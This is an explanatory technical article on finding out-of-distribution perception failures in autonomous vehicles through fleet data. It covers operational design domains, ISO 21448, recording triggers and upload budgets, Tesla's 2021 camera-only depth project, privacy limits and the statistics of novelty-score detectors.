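# Using fleet data to find out-of-distribution failures in autonomous vehicles

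## Operating domains, training distributions and fleet data

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. Engineers train much of that software on recorded examples of roads and traffic, and it becomes less reliable when sensor data is unlike those examples. Such data is usually called out-of-distribution (OOD) input, and an OOD failure is an error caused by such input. Developers cannot list in advance every object, road layout and lighting condition that a car will meet, so companies look for these failures in fleet data, the recordings and summaries that vehicles send back from ordinary use.

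### Perception and the levels of automation

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe an autonomous system as a sequence of four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) sense the surroundings. In the understanding stage, the perception component turns pixels or clouds of laser points into a description of the surroundings, such as the class and position of each object, the lanes, and the free space ahead. A planner chooses a path from that description, and controllers then steer and brake. The planner relies almost entirely on the description, so the path it chooses doesn't account for a pedestrian whom the perception component missed.

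Engineers score a perception component by comparing its output with ground truth, a trusted record of what was there. A miss is a real object that the component did not detect. A false alarm is a detection of an object that was not there, and it can make a car brake hard unnecessarily. Most detectors give each candidate object a confidence score, and engineers set the threshold above which a candidate counts as a detection. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but adds misses.

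*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the car supplier Bosch, points out that standard training methods ignore how much more dangerous some of these errors are than others. Mistaking a person for road surface, for example, is more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. The paper also warns that ground truth can be wrong, because it comes from human annotators, other sensors or algorithms, all of which make mistakes. Wrong labels can make a detector look better or worse than it is.

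The consequences of a miss depend on whether anyone is watching the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the industry's six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed. At Level 2 it does both, while the driver watches for hazards and corrects the system. A Level 3 system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system also handles its own failures, stopping the car safely if necessary, and the people on board are passengers. Level 5 lifts the restrictions on where and when the system may drive.

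People commonly call Level 2 driver assistance, although SAE International reserves that name for Level 1. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. The levels describe the roles the manufacturer intended, so a person using a Level 2 feature is still the driver even while looking at a phone. The levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car may offer both Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 traffic-jam feature.

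### Permitted conditions and familiar data

Every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work. The manufacturer chooses these conditions, which typically include road type, speed, weather, time of day and location. SAE's examples include a Level 3 feature for heavy traffic on designated freeways and a Level 4 vehicle that drives slowly in designated urban centres.

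An ODD describes operating conditions in human terms. The training distribution is the statistical pattern of the sensor data the model learned from, down to individual pixels and laser points. Abrecht and colleagues argue that no written ODD can reach that level of detail, because lighting, texture, colour and position can combine in a practically infinite number of ways. Developers can only sample the permitted conditions, and the sample misses rare events, so the training data never cover everything the ODD allows.

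An OOD input is unlike the training data, whether or not the ODD permits the situation. Usage varies, and Hodge and colleagues also call anything beyond the ODD out-of-distribution "with respect to the ODD". The table separates the limits of the training data from those of the ODD for an imaginary feature that may drive on European motorways, by day, in dry weather.

| | Familiar to the model | Unfamiliar to the model |
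|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD** | Midday traffic on a dry motorway with clear lane markings | A lorry on its side across two lanes, its underside facing the camera |
| **Outside the ODD** | A city street at noon, which the training recordings include but the feature may not drive on | A snow-covered mountain road at night, which the training recordings lack |

The overturned lorry is the most dangerous of these cases for an automated system. According to SAE International, designers build Level 3 and 4 features to monitor their ODD limits and prevent operation outside them. When snow begins to fall, a Level 3 feature limited to dry weather alerts the person to take over, and a Level 4 feature with the same limit stops safely if nobody does. But when a lorry overturns on a dry motorway, the road and weather still meet the ODD conditions. The ODD check therefore raises no alarm, and the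 car may continue at full speed using a description of the scene that omits the lorry.

Abrecht and colleagues illustrate such a failure with a road sign that orders traffic to stop but resembles nothing in the training data. The network does not recognise the sign, so the planner receives no signal to stop and the car drives on. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also means stop, the error causes no harm. Unfamiliar inputs make errors more likely but not certain, and only some errors become hazards.

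A system copes much better when it can tell that it is in difficulty. SAE's standard gives the example of a Level 4 vehicle that meets unannounced road works inside its operational design domain, signals to a remote human that it cannot proceed, and receives a new path. Researchers have developed out-of-distribution scores, which rate how unfamiliar an input is, partly to provide such a warning when the domain's written conditions do not.

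This ranking of dangers assumes that the system enforces its ODD. Under SAE's standard, a Level 2 system is not expected to do this, and the driver decides when to switch the feature on. A driver can try a motorway assistant on the snowy mountain road, where it probably makes even more errors per kilometre, and the driver's attention is then the main protection. Even at higher levels, the system can miss an exit from its ODD. Hodge and colleagues note that recognising one is difficult in complex surroundings.

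Models can also fail on familiar data. The same review gives a rare European traffic sign with only a few training images as an example of a gap in the data. It also describes a model that fails to learn a particular sign because developers tuned the training for the best overall score. More recordings may not fix the second problem, because it comes from how the model learned.

Unfamiliar inputs can also appear over time, even when nobody has changed the car or its ODD. For example, when electric scooters appeared on city streets, many training sets contained none. According to Abrecht and colleagues, a detector would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. A planner that uses walking pace to predict pedestrian movement will then mispredict the scooter's position.

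### New objects and changed images

Engineers often call a rare and difficult situation a corner case. Older catalogues define corner cases by example, and one lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, even though the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) cite this contradiction in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* and propose a definition based on data instead.

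Let x be a sensor sample such as an image, y its correct label, and P the distribution of the data seen in training. A new sample is a corner case if and only if P(x, y) ≈ 0, which means that the training data contain practically nothing like it. The definition then separates two ways of being unusual:

- In a semantic corner case the image as a whole looks ordinary, so P(x) > 0, but part of it shows something new. For that part, and for its label, the probability is close to zero. A sofa on a sunlit motorway is an example.
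- In a covariate corner case the whole image looks unusual, so P(x) ≈ 0, but its content is familiar, so P(y) > 0. Cars in fog are still cars.

Hodge and colleagues use related terms for changes in a whole stream of data. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label, p(y|x), stays the same, as when a model trained on daytime images is used at night. In a semantic shift, the labels change, because a new class of object appears or an existing label changes meaning. Covariate shift can also start inside the vehicle, for instance when a camera blurs or its mounting begins to vibrate. A check on the weather would therefore miss a dirty lens on a dry, sunny day.

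A strange object may occupy only a small patch of the frame and barely affect a single score for the whole image. Schmidt and colleagues therefore use pixel-by-pixel uncertainty to find new objects and a separate whole-image score to find changes such as fog. Because real roads can present both at once, they also tested the combination by adding artificial fog to Lost and Found, a collection of road images with unexpected obstacles.

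Under this definition, a corner case stops being one once similar samples enter the training set. Two companies with different recordings therefore have different corner cases, and each company's list changes when it retrains. Fleet data can supply the missing samples. But the definition is based on coverage rather than error, so it can include rare samples that a model handles well. It also misses some dangers. A scene may look normal until a child runs out from behind a parked car, and the remedy there is to drive slowly past parked cars.

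### The scenario areas of ISO 21448

A car can behave dangerously even when every part works. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the international standard for this problem. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 applies to driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5, and its 2022 edition added a chapter on the period after release, when manufacturers must keep monitoring vehicles in use.

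The standard's account of a hazard begins with a functional insufficiency, which ISO (2021) defined in a draft as either a gap in the specification or a limitation of performance. The weakness may lie dormant for years until a triggering condition, some feature of the scene, sets it off. In the stop-sign example the weakness is a network that never learned from similar signs, and the triggering condition is the unfamiliar sign. The network's output is then wrong, and the car may fail to stop. (A triggering condition has nothing to do with the triggers that start a recording on a vehicle.)

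ISO 21448 assigns every relevant scenario to one of four areas, according to whether engineers know about it and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) describes what the standard requires for the two hazardous areas. Engineers evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios directly and modify the system until that risk is acceptable. They have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, and then show by statistical testing that the risk from those still undiscovered is low enough. The aim is to shrink the unknown hazardous area. Each discovery moves a scenario from unknown to known, and a successful fix then makes it non-hazardous.

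"Unknown" here means unknown to the engineers, and "unfamiliar" means unfamiliar to the model. A case can be one without being the other. Every developer knows that wheelchair users exist, yet a training set may contain very few of them. Perhaps nobody has considered a pedestrian carrying a mattress on their head, but the detector may still detect them without trouble.

Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of an area measures how many scenarios it contains, not how risky they are. Risk also depends on the severity of the harm and on exposure, meaning how often the situation occurs. Fixing a hundred rare scenarios may therefore reduce risk less than fixing one common one.

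Exposure is also easy to miscalculate, because triggering conditions and dangerous situations often occur together. Icy weather, for example, can both block a sensor and make roads slippery. Suppose that a sensor is blocked in 1% of driving hours and that roads are slippery in 2%. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.02% of hours. But if ice blocks the sensor in 10% of the slippery hours, they coincide in 0.2%, ten times as often. The standard requires developers to account for this dependence when they use exposure in a safety argument, and they need representative records of real driving to estimate it.

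### Customer cars, robotaxis and test cars

Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that only customers' cars can supply some of those records, because unexpected takeovers by ordinary drivers happen only in those cars. They also assume that fixed roadside sensors cannot represent traffic as a whole.

Customer cars also far outnumber robotaxis. In *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, a Tencent News report on Tesla's results, 苏 (2026) gives 1.74 million active subscriptions to FSD (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system, and more than 10 million cars delivered to date. Tesla (2026) reports over 486,000 deliveries in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had about 4,000 vehicles in October and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). At its third-quarter rate, Tesla delivers about nine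 times as many cars in a week as Waymo operates. Tesla's customer cars have also driven much farther than its unsupervised robotaxis. 苏 reports more than 160 million km driven with FSD in Europe, compared with nearly 3.2 million km by robotaxis with nobody supervising.

Larger fleets usually have poorer sensors. Carmakers have to keep sensors affordable for buyers, and Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo's robotaxis also carry lidar and radar, so engineers can check one sensor against another. Developers can equip dedicated test cars with still better reference sensors to establish ground truth, and put trained drivers at the wheel. But they have few such cars and choose the routes, so the recordings reflect what someone already thought worth testing.

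Access to raw data follows a similar order. A test car can record everything. A robotaxi returns to a depot, where its operator can copy recordings of whole trips, subject to privacy limits for passengers and passers-by. Customer cars have tighter limits on storage, wireless bandwidth and the use of personal data, so most of their sensor data never leaves the vehicle.

One response is to send summaries. In the method that Reichenbächer and colleagues are developing, software divides a drive into actions, such as following or changing lanes, and fits a curve to each vehicle's movement during the action. In their example the curve is a fifth-degree polynomial, so six coefficients replace a series of measured positions. These summaries are useful for studying traffic, and engineers can replay them in simulation. But they are poorly suited to finding perception failures because they are built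 from the objects that the car's sensors and software detected, so a pedestrian the car missed is also missing from the summary. To find that failure, engineers need the raw images or independent evidence, such as the driver braking suddenly.

Pooling the fleets does not remove these differences. A change of camera, mounting position or image processing alters the sensor data even on the same street, and Abrecht and colleagues warn that test results from one set-up may not predict performance on another. They add that a mixture of cameras can be useful in training if engineers handle it carefully, since it exposes the model to more variety. A miss on a robotaxi gives engineers good reason to look for the same miss on a customer car, but they have to check for it using that car's own sensors.

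## How a vehicle decides what to record and upload

In a hypothetical case, a customer's car is steering itself under driver assistance as it approaches the overturned lorry on the dry motorway. The perception component misses the lorry. The driver notices it late, brakes hard and stops in time. The car's memory holds the images that would explain the miss, and its software must save them before newer images replace them.

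### From the camera to the test set

When a detector reports an empty lane and the driver has to brake for a lorry, the most useful images come from before the braking, while the lorry was growing larger in the frame. A recorder that started when the driver braked would miss them. Recording systems therefore use a rolling buffer, a fixed block of memory in which each new frame overwrites the oldest. When a trigger fires, the software copies the buffer, usually with a few seconds of what follows, into a saved clip.

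Reis, Rigoll and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection*, describe one design in which a data manager caches the latest sensor values and vehicle signals. Each trigger has its own small program that checks the trigger's condition when relevant data arrive. If any trigger fires, a logger saves the cache with the names of the active triggers. Engineers can later use those names to separate clips triggered by hard braking from those triggered by a sensor conflict.

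The car then compresses the clip and uploads it when it has a suitable connection. Compression discards fine detail, so a detector that failed on the live image may succeed on the compressed copy. On the company's servers, people and large neural networks label the clip, which supplies the ground truth the car lacked. Engineers put some labelled clips into the training set and keep others for testing. They have to keep all the frames of a clip in the same set, because neighbouring frames of the same lorry are almost identical, and a model trained on one would easily pass a test on the next.

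### The upload budget

*Tesla Vision*, a viewer's notes on a 2021 Tesla talk, gives enough detail to work out a raw data rate. Each of the car's eight cameras produces 36 frames a second, at 1280 × 960 pixels with three colour values per pixel. At one byte per colour value, the total is

8 × 36 × 1280 × 960 × 3 ≈ 1.06 billion bytes per second,

or about 3.8 terabytes an hour. Cars with more sensors produce more. Reis, Rigoll and colleagues (2025), in *A Feedback-Control Framework for Efficient Dataset Collection from In-Vehicle Data Streams*, put the rate at up to 2.5 gigabytes a second for cars equipped for autonomous driving.

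If a car drives for an hour a day, its cameras produce about 115 terabytes of raw video a month. If the carmaker allows one gigabyte of uploads per car per month, the car can upload less than one second of that video.

Compression greatly increases how much driving a car can upload, but the car must still discard most of it. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, which is undated, gives the size of fleet-learning clips as up to "several MBs". If a ten-second clip takes five megabytes, the one-gigabyte monthly allowance covers 200 clips, or 33 minutes, and the car discards the other 98% of the month's driving. A larger allowance would shift the problem to the servers, since a million cars sending one gigabyte each already deliver a petabyte a month that must be stored and labeled.

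### What different triggers catch

Hard braking and heavy steering are the standard examples of in-vehicle triggers, according to Kognic's *Scaling curation for fleet data*. They need very little computing and, because they rely on the driver's reaction, can catch cases where the perception system missed an object entirely. But drivers brake for many reasons, such as nearly missing an exit, so many of the clips contain no perception error.

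Driver takeovers are ambiguous in the same way. *BATON* (2026), a dataset of switches between human and automated control, lists an earlier collection, ADAS-TO, whose 15,659 real-world takeover clips contain forward video and vehicle signals but no view of the driver. *BATON* adds video from a cabin camera, which may help to distinguish a driver reacting to danger from one who wanted to drive. Neither kind of event reveals a failure that nobody reacts to, such as when the detector misses a pedestrian standing on the pavement and the driver has no reason to brake.

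A conflict between sensors can expose that miss. If lidar detects an object where the camera-based detector finds nothing, the software can save the clip without any action by the driver. At least one of them is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. On Tesla's older cars, the radar was sometimes wrong, and *Tesla Vision* describes it producing false obstacles at manhole covers and bridges. The trigger also fails when both sensors make the same mistake. A car with only cameras can compare overlapping views, but darkness or glare may affect them all.

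A vehicle can trigger recording when a detection flickers, which requires no second sensor. At 36 frames a second, a pedestrian who disappears from the detector's output for three frames and then returns was missing for a twelfth of a second. A person can't disappear and return that quickly, so either something blocked the view or the detector failed. This trigger is good at finding objects close to the detection threshold, but it cannot find steady errors. If the detector misses an overturned lorry in every frame, the output shows an empty lane with no flicker.

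When engineers know what their data lacks, they can ask the fleet to record a particular object or place. The software company Sonatus offers geofence triggers, which respond to a car's location, along with triggers based on vehicle signals, diagnostics and schedules. A geofence trigger can record every drive through a certain tunnel, even if the perception component performs badly there. Requesting clips of wheelchair users is harder because software on the car must recognise a wheelchair user before it can save the clip. Engineers can lower the detection threshold for the trigger alone, but this also saves more irrelevant clips. They also can't request objects they haven't thought of.

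Other triggers score how unfamiliar the input looks, or compare the driver's actions with those chosen by software that runs without controlling the vehicle. Whichever triggers a vehicle uses, the saved clips over-represent the moments that set them off, so the error rate in those clips does not match the rate in ordinary driving.

### Tesla's depth-and-velocity project

The best-known project built on hand-written triggers is a 2021 project at Tesla. Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, described it that June at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition. Tesla wanted to remove radar from its cars and have a neural network estimate the distance, velocity and acceleration of surrounding objects from camera images alone. The radar reported false obstacles and tended to lose track of a car ahead when it braked very hard.

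The network needed a large, varied set of accurately labeled videos. The team wrote 221 triggers by hand to find suitable footage, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* (2021). TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) describes some triggers that responded to disagreement between cameras, or between a camera and the radar. Others picked out scenes that engineers expected to be difficult, such as tunnel entrances and exits, or cars with objects on top. The triggers took four months to develop.

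Tesla trained a network on an initial dataset, then released it to customers' cars in shadow mode, where it ran without controlling anything. Software compared its output with the older network's output, the radar and the driver's behaviour, and the triggers collected clips of apparent errors and special scenes. Engineers turned wrong predictions into unit tests, small automatic checks for a known fault. They also corrected labels, added similar examples to the training data, adjusted the triggers and retrained the network. The team went through this cycle seven times.

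Most of the labelling was automatic. Because it took place offline, Tesla could use networks too large and slow to run in a car, and those networks could use later frames as well as earlier ones. If a cloud of dust briefly hides a vehicle, the frames before and after help the network estimate where the vehicle was in between. Tesla also checked the labels against radar readings, and people cleaned up the results, though Karpathy didn't say how much human work this took. Cars built without radar couldn't provide those readings, so the project depended partly on the sensor it was meant to replace.

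The final dataset held about one million ten-second clips, or roughly 2,800 hours of driving, with six billion labelled objects. A million cars that each drive an hour a day together cover that much driving in about four minutes, on average. The dataset took up 1.5 petabytes, or 1.5 gigabytes per clip, which is hundreds of times the clip size in Tesla's disclosure. Lighter compression, more cameras per clip or stored labels might explain the difference.

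Karpathy presented some evidence that the new network was better. In one example from *Tesla Vision*, it began slowing for a stationary object 180 metres away, whereas the older system first detected the object at 110 metres. The crash data were too limited to settle much. The older system had about one crash per five million miles, and the new one had covered only 1.7 million miles on Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, in which the old rate would predict a third of a crash.

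Shapiro's *Tesla Unveils Top AV Training Supercomputer Powered by NVIDIA A100 GPUs* reports that Tesla ran the network through the recorded scenarios until it made no mistakes. That result applies only to those scenarios. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported that after Tesla released a camera-only version of its Full Self-Driving software in July 2021, owners posted videos of cars failing to detect concrete pillars. In the same article, Kilian Weinberger, a computer vision researcher at Cornell, argued that more data bring diminishing returns because some cases are unique. That is a fair objection to training on past failures, though a fleet can still show which cases that seem unique recur.

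When an audience member asked Karpathy whether software could create the triggers automatically, he was doubtful. He said that general triggers "will not correctly represent the error modes", and that a person has to realise that something like a tunnel exit will be difficult.

Tesla still uses triggers to collect rare cases, judging by *Tesla unveils advanced AI and simulation tools to accelerate Full Self-Driving*, EVBase's account of an October 2025 talk by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI. According to the same account, the fleet produces 500 years of driving data a day, which is about 4.4 million hours, or roughly 1,600 times the length of the whole 2021 dataset.

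### Choosing data inside the vehicle

A fixed trigger responds to the same road works in the same way, however many clips of them the dataset already contains. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) proposes a closed loop in which the car would keep a running estimate of the dataset's contents, compare it with a target, and save a new sample only if it brought the dataset closer to that target. The paper describes a design and doesn't measure any savings, but the 2025 feedback-control study by Reis and colleagues tests a simple version.

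Its aim was a set of images balanced by the number of visible vehicles. For each image, a detector counts the vehicles, z. The software tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that count and, after a warm-up period, saves the image with probability

1 − exp(−(z − μ)² / 2σ²).

The method never selects an image with exactly the average count. An image one standard deviation from the average has a 39% chance of selection, and an image two standard deviations away has an 86% chance. On a 20-minute drive, the method kept 817 of 1,356 images, a 39.8% reduction. The coefficient of variation, which is lower for a more balanced set, fell from 0.73 to 0.54.

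That saving is small compared with the 98% needed to meet the upload budget, so a filter like this would have to work alongside stricter triggers. The loop is also less closed than the name suggests, because even images that the software discards update the mean and standard deviation. The feedback therefore reflects the images the vehicle encounters more than the ones it saves. The count comes from a detector, so missed vehicles distort it.

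Which data a vehicle keeps can matter more than how much it discards. In a test on artificial data, a variant designed for even coverage kept only 877 of 6,000 points, partly because it rejected everything beyond a set distance from the mean. That would include the OOD samples that engineers looking for failures most want.

*A Data-Driven Novelty Score for Diverse In-Vehicle Data Recording* (Reis, Ransiek and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger reduction in data. Its filter discarded over 90% of a stream of traffic-sign images, and a classifier trained on the rest did at least as well as before. But the stream was eight copies of one dataset, so 87.5% of it was redundant. Without the repetition, discarding 10% of the images raised test accuracy from 42% to 44%. The experiment can't show how much a real fleet could discard, because that depends on how repetitive the fleet's driving is.

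Any such filter has to run on a car's limited hardware. In *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training*, Bally, Schötz and Limbrunner (2026) built a system in which engineers send small trigger functions to a car from a central server, and each function runs as a separate process. They replayed recorded sensor data to a small Nvidia computer, measured the average time from new data to a recording decision, and compared it with the time for ordinary programs in ROS 2, a common robotics framework.

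| Trigger | Separate functions | Ordinary ROS 2 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Rough road, from vibration | 0.87 ms | 1.67 ms |
| Braking in the dark, from motion and camera data | 42.7 ms | 71.0 ms |
| Chosen objects, from a neural detector | 191.8 ms | 532.3 ms |

A delay of 0.2 seconds doesn't affect the recording if the rolling buffer holds ten seconds. But it limits how many frames the trigger can examine, since a camera running at 36 frames a second produces about seven in that time. The detector also brought the computer close to its memory limit, leaving little room for a second trigger of the same kind. Bally and colleagues measured speed, memory and power, but not how much data the triggers would save.

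The trigger language from Reis and colleagues is meant to reduce the months of work that writing triggers by hand takes. An engineer types a request, such as "pedestrians in snow." A language model breaks it into yes-or-no conditions, in this case whether a person is present and whether it is snowing, and combines them into a trigger. Each condition runs code prepared in advance for the vehicle, so the model doesn't write new software for the car.

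In a test of the idea on 35 labelled road images, two attempts at the same request produced triggers that were about 96% alike by edit distance, compared with 51% when the model wrote ordinary code. The triggers also ran faster, but they found only 66% of the relevant images, against 76% for ordinary code. The sample is too small to rank the methods with confidence. Still, a car that overwrites its buffer cannot recover what a trigger misses, so losing a third of the relevant images would be a serious drawback, even with faster and more consistent triggers. Karpathy's objection also still applies, because someone must think to ask for pedestrians in snow.

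### Searching the clips already uploaded

Engineers can run new searches on clips already on a server. Many search tools use vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. One common type turns an image into a vector v, which is a list of numbers, and a phrase into a vector q. Training makes the vectors for matching images and phrases point in similar directions. A search for "wheelchair user at night" ranks the stored images by cosine similarity, q·v / (‖q‖‖v‖). The server needs to compute v only once per image, so later searches take little computation.

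A distant wheelchair barely changes v, so SOLA, one of the tools Reis and colleagues list, searches individual objects. Another approach is to ask a larger vision-language model a yes-or-no question about every image. In the 35-image test, such a model found 75% of the relevant images, but it was the slowest method, and each new question requires another pass through the archive. If a search finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the archive contains no such case.

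Carmakers' suppliers now build such searches into their development process. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* reports daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles and describes Meteor, a tool that searches the data using a hypothesis about a failure.

AIDE, a data engine that Liang and colleagues presented in 2024, automates more of the cycle. As Bally and colleagues describe it, vision-language models look for gaps in the dataset, and the system retrains an object detector to fill them, then checks whether the retraining worked. This could reveal a missing category that no engineer had thought to request. But the models may share a weakness with the detector, in which case they could miss the gap and wrongly confirm that the retraining worked. AIDE also searches stored data rather than a live stream from a car, so it cannot find an overturned lorry if no trigger saved the recording.

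### Privacy and consent

Road video shows faces, number plates and people's homes. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation defines information about an identifiable person as personal data. A carmaker needs a legal basis to collect it, must limit collection to what its purpose requires, and cannot keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. Uploading everything would therefore be hard to justify, even over a free and unlimited connection. A narrow trigger with a stated purpose is easier to defend. Tesla states that it collects fleet-learning clips "only in limited scenarios".

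Owners can agree to share recordings from their own cars, but they can't consent for the other people recorded. Carmakers can blur faces and plates to protect those people, but blurring alters the image and may remove the detail that caused a failure. Owners may also refuse to share, and if they refuse more often in some countries than in others, the dataset will contain fewer of those countries' roads. If someone in a lawfully collected clip successfully demands its erasure, engineers have to find and delete every copy. If they remove a clip from the test set, later scores on that set are no longer strictly comparable with earlier ones.

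## How software scores an input as unfamiliar

Hand-written triggers find the situations that engineers thought to describe. An out-of-distribution score measures how unfamiliar an input is, so the car can save any clip that scores above a threshold without anyone describing the situation first. Ranjbar (2021), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, used such a score to flag scenes in which a neural network's decisions are less reliable, and suggested that it could also pick out new training data. Mistakes are less serious in data collection, where a false trigger only wastes an upload, than in driving, where a false warning may make the car slow down or hand control back to the driver.

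### Four families of score

Many perception networks end by giving each class a raw number called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The simplest OOD score is based on the largest of these probabilities. If no class stands out, the software treats the input as unfamiliar. A related score, the energy, keeps information about the size of the logits that softmax discards:

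E = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose the logits for car, lorry and pedestrian are 10, 2 and 1 in one image, and 1, −7 and −8 in another. The gaps between the logits are the same in both images, so softmax gives "car" a probability of 99.95% both times. But the energy is about −10 for the first image and −1 for the second, and a higher energy suggests a less familiar input. Both scores take almost no extra computation, because the network has already computed the logits.

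*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers designed most OOD scores for classifying whole images, and very few for object detection. A detector gives class scores only to candidate objects. If it proposes no candidate where an overturned lorry lies, there may be no low-confidence box to score.

Distance scores use the layers before the output, which turn an image x into a list of numbers e(x), its features. The Mahalanobis distance compares these features with the average features μ_c of each training class c:

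D(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

The matrix Σ describes how the features vary together in the training data, so a deviation counts for more in directions where those data vary little. With 256 features, Σ⁻¹ has 65,536 entries, and each class needs roughly that many multiplications, far fewer than the network itself needs. A nearest-neighbour score instead measures the distance to the closest training examples. It requires no assumption about how the data are distributed, but the car has to store and search the examples. At four bytes per feature, a million examples take up about a gigabyte.

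Reconstruction scores use a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image x into a few values and rebuilds it as x̂. Engineers train the autoencoder on familiar images, expecting it to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, and use the error ‖x − x̂‖² as the score. The car must run this extra network on every frame it scores. Pixel error is also a poor measure of how unfamiliar an image's content is, because a familiar tree with thousands of leaves can be harder to rebuild than a strange but plain grey object.

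The last family of methods measures disagreement within an ensemble, a set of networks that engineers train from different random starting points. The networks usually agree on familiar data but may disagree on unfamiliar data. For M networks that give a class the probabilities p₁, …, p_M, with average p̄, one measure of disagreement is the variance, (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ − p̄)². The method fails when every network makes the same mistake. Five networks take about five times the computation of one, so ensembles are easier to use on a server, to re-score clips that cars have already uploaded. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant, runs a single network several times with random parts switched off, which saves memory but not much time.

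### From a score to an alarm

Engineers usually set the threshold from the scores of familiar data. Dario and colleagues, who study aircraft cameras used to find runways, measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in their training images. They set limits at the extremes of each property, for example at the 1% quantile, and flagged any image outside at least one limit. Combining tests raises the false-alarm rate. If each of four independent tests flags 1% of familiar images, together they flag 3.9%.

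Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high when novel frames are rare. Suppose that one frame in 100,000 is novel, and that a detector catches 95% of novel frames and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Ten million frames then contain 100 novel ones, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 99,999 ordinary frames, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is correct.

In general, if π is the share of frames that are novel, r the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of ordinary frames that it wrongly flags, the proportion of alarms that are real is

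rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Catching every novel frame would barely help, because only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.00095%, or one ordinary frame in 105,000. At 1%, a camera running at 36 frames a second would raise an alarm about every three seconds. A person who spent a minute reviewing each alarm would need more than 17 hours to find one real case.

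Software can merge alarms from neighbouring frames into one clip, so there are fewer to review. Requiring several alarms in a row filters out only some false alarms, because whatever caused the first one, such as a shadow, is usually still there in the next frame. A car with a fixed upload allowance can also rank its clips and send only the highest-scoring ones to a server, where a larger model ranks them again.

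A single threshold may not suit a whole journey. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) examined the errors of software that predicts how other road users will move. The errors clustered around several typical levels and moved between them over time. A threshold suited to a quiet road would trigger constantly in a busy city centre, where prediction is difficult. The paper's method estimates the current error level and adjusts the threshold to match.

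### Results on driving data

Researchers often report a detector's AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input receives a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%. AUROC does not depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, so a detector with an AUROC of 99% can still produce mostly false alarms.

Schmidt and colleagues trained segmentation networks, which label every pixel, on the Cityscapes street images. To score a new image, they averaged its features over the whole frame and compared the result with the training images. One method measured the distance to the 50th nearest training image, and another used a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped curves fitted to the training features. They also tried scoring images by averaging each network's uncertainty across pixels.

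| Unfamiliar images | Gaussian mixture, AUROC | Nearest neighbour, AUROC | Averaged uncertainty in two networks, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (fog, rain, snow and night) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 29.5% and 44.9% |
| A2D2 (a different driving dataset) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 37.0% and 18.5% |
| Indian roads | 99.8% | 99.8% | 9.5% and 70.2% |
| Cityscapes with artificial rain | 99.1% | 98.9% | 44.6% and 49.7% |
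| Cityscapes with artificial fog | 84.5% | 85.1% | 50.2% and 66.0% |

Averaged uncertainty did worse than guessing in most tests. One network was usually more certain about Indian roads than about the streets it had trained on. The feature-based scores did far better, but part of their success may come from detecting a different camera. A2D2 and Cityscapes both consist largely of ordinary driving in Germany, yet the detectors separated them almost perfectly. They did less well when artificial rain and fog were added to images from the original camera. The detectors would lose this advantage if a carmaker compared new recordings with old ones from the same camera.

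The low score for fog is not very worrying because it came from the lightest fog, which affected segmentation less. The AUROC there was only 67.8%, but the better network still scored 75.8% on a standard measure of segmentation accuracy. In the densest fog, accuracy fell to 68.5% and the AUROC rose to 98.5%. Small unfamiliar areas are a bigger problem for a whole-image score. When Schmidt and colleagues simulated a sensor fault with a white box, the detector was unreliable if the box covered less than about 0.7% of the image. In a 1280 × 960 frame, that is a square about 93 pixels wide, and a distant obstacle can easily be smaller.

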